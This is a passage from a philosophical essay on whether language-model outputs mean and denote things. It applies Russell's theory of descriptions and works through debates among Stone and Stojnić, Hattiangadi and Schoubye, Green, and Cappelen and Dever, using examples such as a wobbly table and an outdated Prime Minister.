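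Slips of the tongue show that a word can be meaningful even when the speaker did not intend to use that word. But a person who says "rats" instead of "cats" by mistake still has concepts of both animals and intends to speak English. Stone and Stojnić still need to show that a word would keep its meaning if its producer had no intentions at all, and for that they rely mainly on the word's history.

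They also give a case where descriptions override what a speaker had in mind. A friend draws a cockerel and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant Ted to be the frog and Fred the cockerel. The names still go with the animals that fit the descriptions. Similarly, for "Marion Starlight", they hold that if a friend gave similar clues while thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, the text would still be about Robespierre. This conclusion is a little hasty, because their friend's clues leave out the paranoia, which had helped to single Robespierre out.

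### Phatic acts and causal sources

Green argues for the same conclusion without a theory of speech production. He uses the British philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green uttered the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb, but not what it means, it would still mean that the dog barks, and it could be true. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in how the pattern arose. Models are sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings. Unlike Koch's argument about names, this argument covers quantifiers, and therefore "the".

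English* has the same grammar as English, so sensitivity to grammar can't explain why a model's "prime" means *prime* rather than whatever it means in English*. The relevant difference is that the model learned from English texts. Green presents his argument as a way around disputes about the history of words, but it seems to depend on that history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that someone who recites a Swahili sentence intends to recite Swahili.

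Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible*, blame theories of meaning, which they consider "excessively anthropocentric". They would keep the idea that causes outside a system determine what its words are about, but revise the parts that assume a human mind. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the model would refer to the boxer even when giving another Muhammad his credit score.

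The principle also explains names better than it explains the words in a description. On most views numbers don't cause anything, so no prime is the causal source of any text, and the meaning of "prime" needs another explanation. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, proposes a mixed view that would help here. He thinks the structure of a model's internal representations fixes what some words stand for, such as color words, while chains of use fix what others stand for, such as proper names. In "the red house where Peano lived", "red" could then get its meaning in the first way and "Peano" in the second. Russell's analysis doesn't require all the words in a description to get their meanings in the same way.

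According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever have since gone further and defend a "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and makes assertions, so they reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what those intentions would be.

The "if" part of the conditional seems more likely true than not. The best arguments for it all rely on where a model's words came from, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own photocopy example shows that a word's origin can give it a meaning even if the machine that prints it has no intentions. It is unclear whether recombining words preserves their meanings as copying does.

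### Whose table?

Even if the words keep their meanings, those meanings may not be enough to determine what a description denotes. "The smallest prime greater than one million" denotes the same number wherever it appears, but "the table" denotes a particular table only if something narrows down the range of tables.

Suppose a user writes, "My kitchen table wobbles. What should I do?" and the model prints, "Put some folded card under the shortest leg of the table." The user has already singled out a table, and the reply is about that same table. The model has never had contact with it and doesn't need to.

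Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language determine what these expressions refer to. As a conversation goes on, the rules rank the things under discussion by prominence, and a word like "she" picks out the most prominent one that fits. Stojnić has argued that similar rules govern context-dependent expressions in general, which would include "the table". Their evidence that these are rules rather than guesses about what a speaker wants is that people can't set them aside. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people take "her" as a mistake for "him", meaning Reagan. Thatcher is the obvious woman to choose, but it is hard to read "her" as Thatcher even if the speaker explains afterward that she was intended.

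Hattiangadi and Schoubye include quantifying words among those whose meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, so they can treat Russell's "the" in the same way. When they discuss the word "tall", they make an exception for output that is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt, and the wobbly table looks like such a case. But they can't be conceding much, because by their general argument "table" would still mean nothing in the reply, however clear it was which table the user had in mind.

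Suppose the user asks, "Where in my study should I put this lamp?" and the model prints, "On the table by the window." Nobody has mentioned a table, but the question was about the study, so we naturally take the answer to be about the study too. If exactly one table there is by the window, the description denotes it, although nothing in the model could have singled it out. If there is no such table, the description is empty, and if there are two, the uniqueness condition fails. The user's question fixes the room, the room's contents determine what meets the condition, and the model supplies only the condition. The model's own location is irrelevant. Even if its computers are in a data center with a table by the window, no one would think the reply was about that table.

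A friend who gave the same advice by phone, without having seen the study, would also be guessing. If the study had no table, we would say she had guessed wrong, and we would naturally say the same of the model's reply. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the only room the reply is about is the one the user reads into it.

One could avoid narrowing the range of tables by weakening the uniqueness condition. Więckowski (2025), in *Incomplete Descriptions and Qualified Definiteness*, requires instead that all the Fs are alike in certain chosen respects. Two tables of the same design could then both count as "the table". But something has to determine which respects matter, so the question about context arises again. He also keeps the clause that every F is G, so "The table is wobbly" would be false if only one of the two wobbled.

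Green leaves such matters to the people in the conversation. His example is "The metal is not warm enough", which expresses something definite only once it is clear whether they are keeping food warm or working iron. He doesn't expect a model to settle this, because that would mean crediting it with goals. He thinks it may often be enough for the human reader to settle it. That works for the lamp, but it helps less when one program sends another the instruction "Delete the old backup" and no person reads it. If the two programs have been exchanging messages about a folder with one old backup in it, Stone and Stojnić's rules could still pick out that backup.

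### An out-of-date Prime Minister

"The present Prime Minister" needs a date as well as a country. Rishi Sunak was Prime Minister of the United Kingdom until July 5, 2024, when Keir Starmer succeeded him. Suppose a model's training text ends in March 2024, and in August 2024 the model prints, "The present Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak." Let Pxt mean that x is Prime Minister at time t, and let s stand for Sunak. The sentence then means

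∃x(Pxt ∧ ∀y(Pyt → y = x) ∧ x = s)

which is true if t is in March 2024 and false if t is in August.

Nearly anyone who saw the reply in August would call it wrong, which suggests that t is the time when the system printed it. The articles in the training text used "present" for their own dates, but those dates don't determine which time the model's use of it refers to. Someone who learned the word in 1980 doesn't use it to talk about 1980. So the model's description denotes Starmer. The sentence is false because it identifies him with somebody else, and that would be the case even if the training text had never mentioned him.

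An example from Stone and Stojnić about a human speaker supports this. At five o'clock, Dr. X looks at a watch that stopped at four. He points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He intends Mary to receive it at six, but Mary has exchanged rooms with another patient, Jane. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, he or she can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The actual room and time fixed what Dr. X's words meant, whatever he had in mind.

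This example also shows the limits of rules about prominence. They can rank the tables in a conversation, but they cannot provide the date, which comes from the event of speaking or printing. In a live chat, the user reads a reply almost as soon as the system prints it, so it rarely matters which event sets the date. It does matter when a system writes a report overnight and someone opens it a year later. "Present" might then refer to the time of writing, as in a letter, or the time of reading, as "now" does on a sign that says "You are now leaving Ohio". Human writers face the same problem, and readers usually solve it by recognizing the kind of document.

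If no intention lies behind the reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that it isn't about any particular date, so it wasn't strictly false in August, only false on the reading most users would give it. They recommend choosing whichever reading is likely to benefit the reader most, so a user who knows that the training text is old should take the reply to be about March 2024, and will then learn something true. That is good advice for using an old model, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had made no mistake.

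A developer can put the current date in the model's input. This may help the system detect that its information is old and look up the answer. It doesn't change which moment "present" stands for, since the reply would be false with or without the date.

Russell's reply to Strawson suggests another remedy, replacing "present" with a date. "The Prime Minister in March 2024 was Rishi Sunak" is true whenever anyone prints it. Stone and Stojnić doubt that it often helps to reword output to avoid phrases that supposedly need an intention behind them. They test this on an excuse ChatGPT gave Guinzburg for not having mentioned Madonna or Instagram, which ended "because I never saw them". Replacing "them" with the full phrase makes the excuse longer and no less misleading. They are right about that sentence, but adding a date does help, because the reader can see which moment to check.

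### Denoting without referring

A person can use a description that denotes something without referring to anything, as in Donnellan's example of Goldwater. For instance, someone can say "the smallest prime greater than one million" without having a particular number in mind. So even if a model refers to nothing when it prints this phrase, the phrase may still denote 1,000,003.

Stone and Stojnić imagine three chatbots that produce exactly the same conversation. In the first, people, or perhaps a very fast demon, choose all the words. The second retrieves passages of text and stitches them together with simple paraphrases. The third is a language model. Stone and Stojnić hold that the words have the same meaning in all three cases. On their view, the stitching program's description would denote a number, even though nobody would suppose that the program refers to one.

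Green can describe this as semantic reference without speaker's reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think neither kind of reference occurs, although they can agree that the English phrase denotes 1,000,003 when a person uses it. On the Whole Hog Thesis, a model can refer to things much as people do.

The difference matters when a description is wrong. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a party, and the model writes, "The man drinking a martini looks happy." If his glass holds water and nobody else in the picture has a martini, nothing fits the description. Like Donnellan's guest, a person who made the remark would still be talking about the man. A model might be too, if one of its internal states represents him. But the output of a model that refers to nothing is about the man only if he is drinking a martini.
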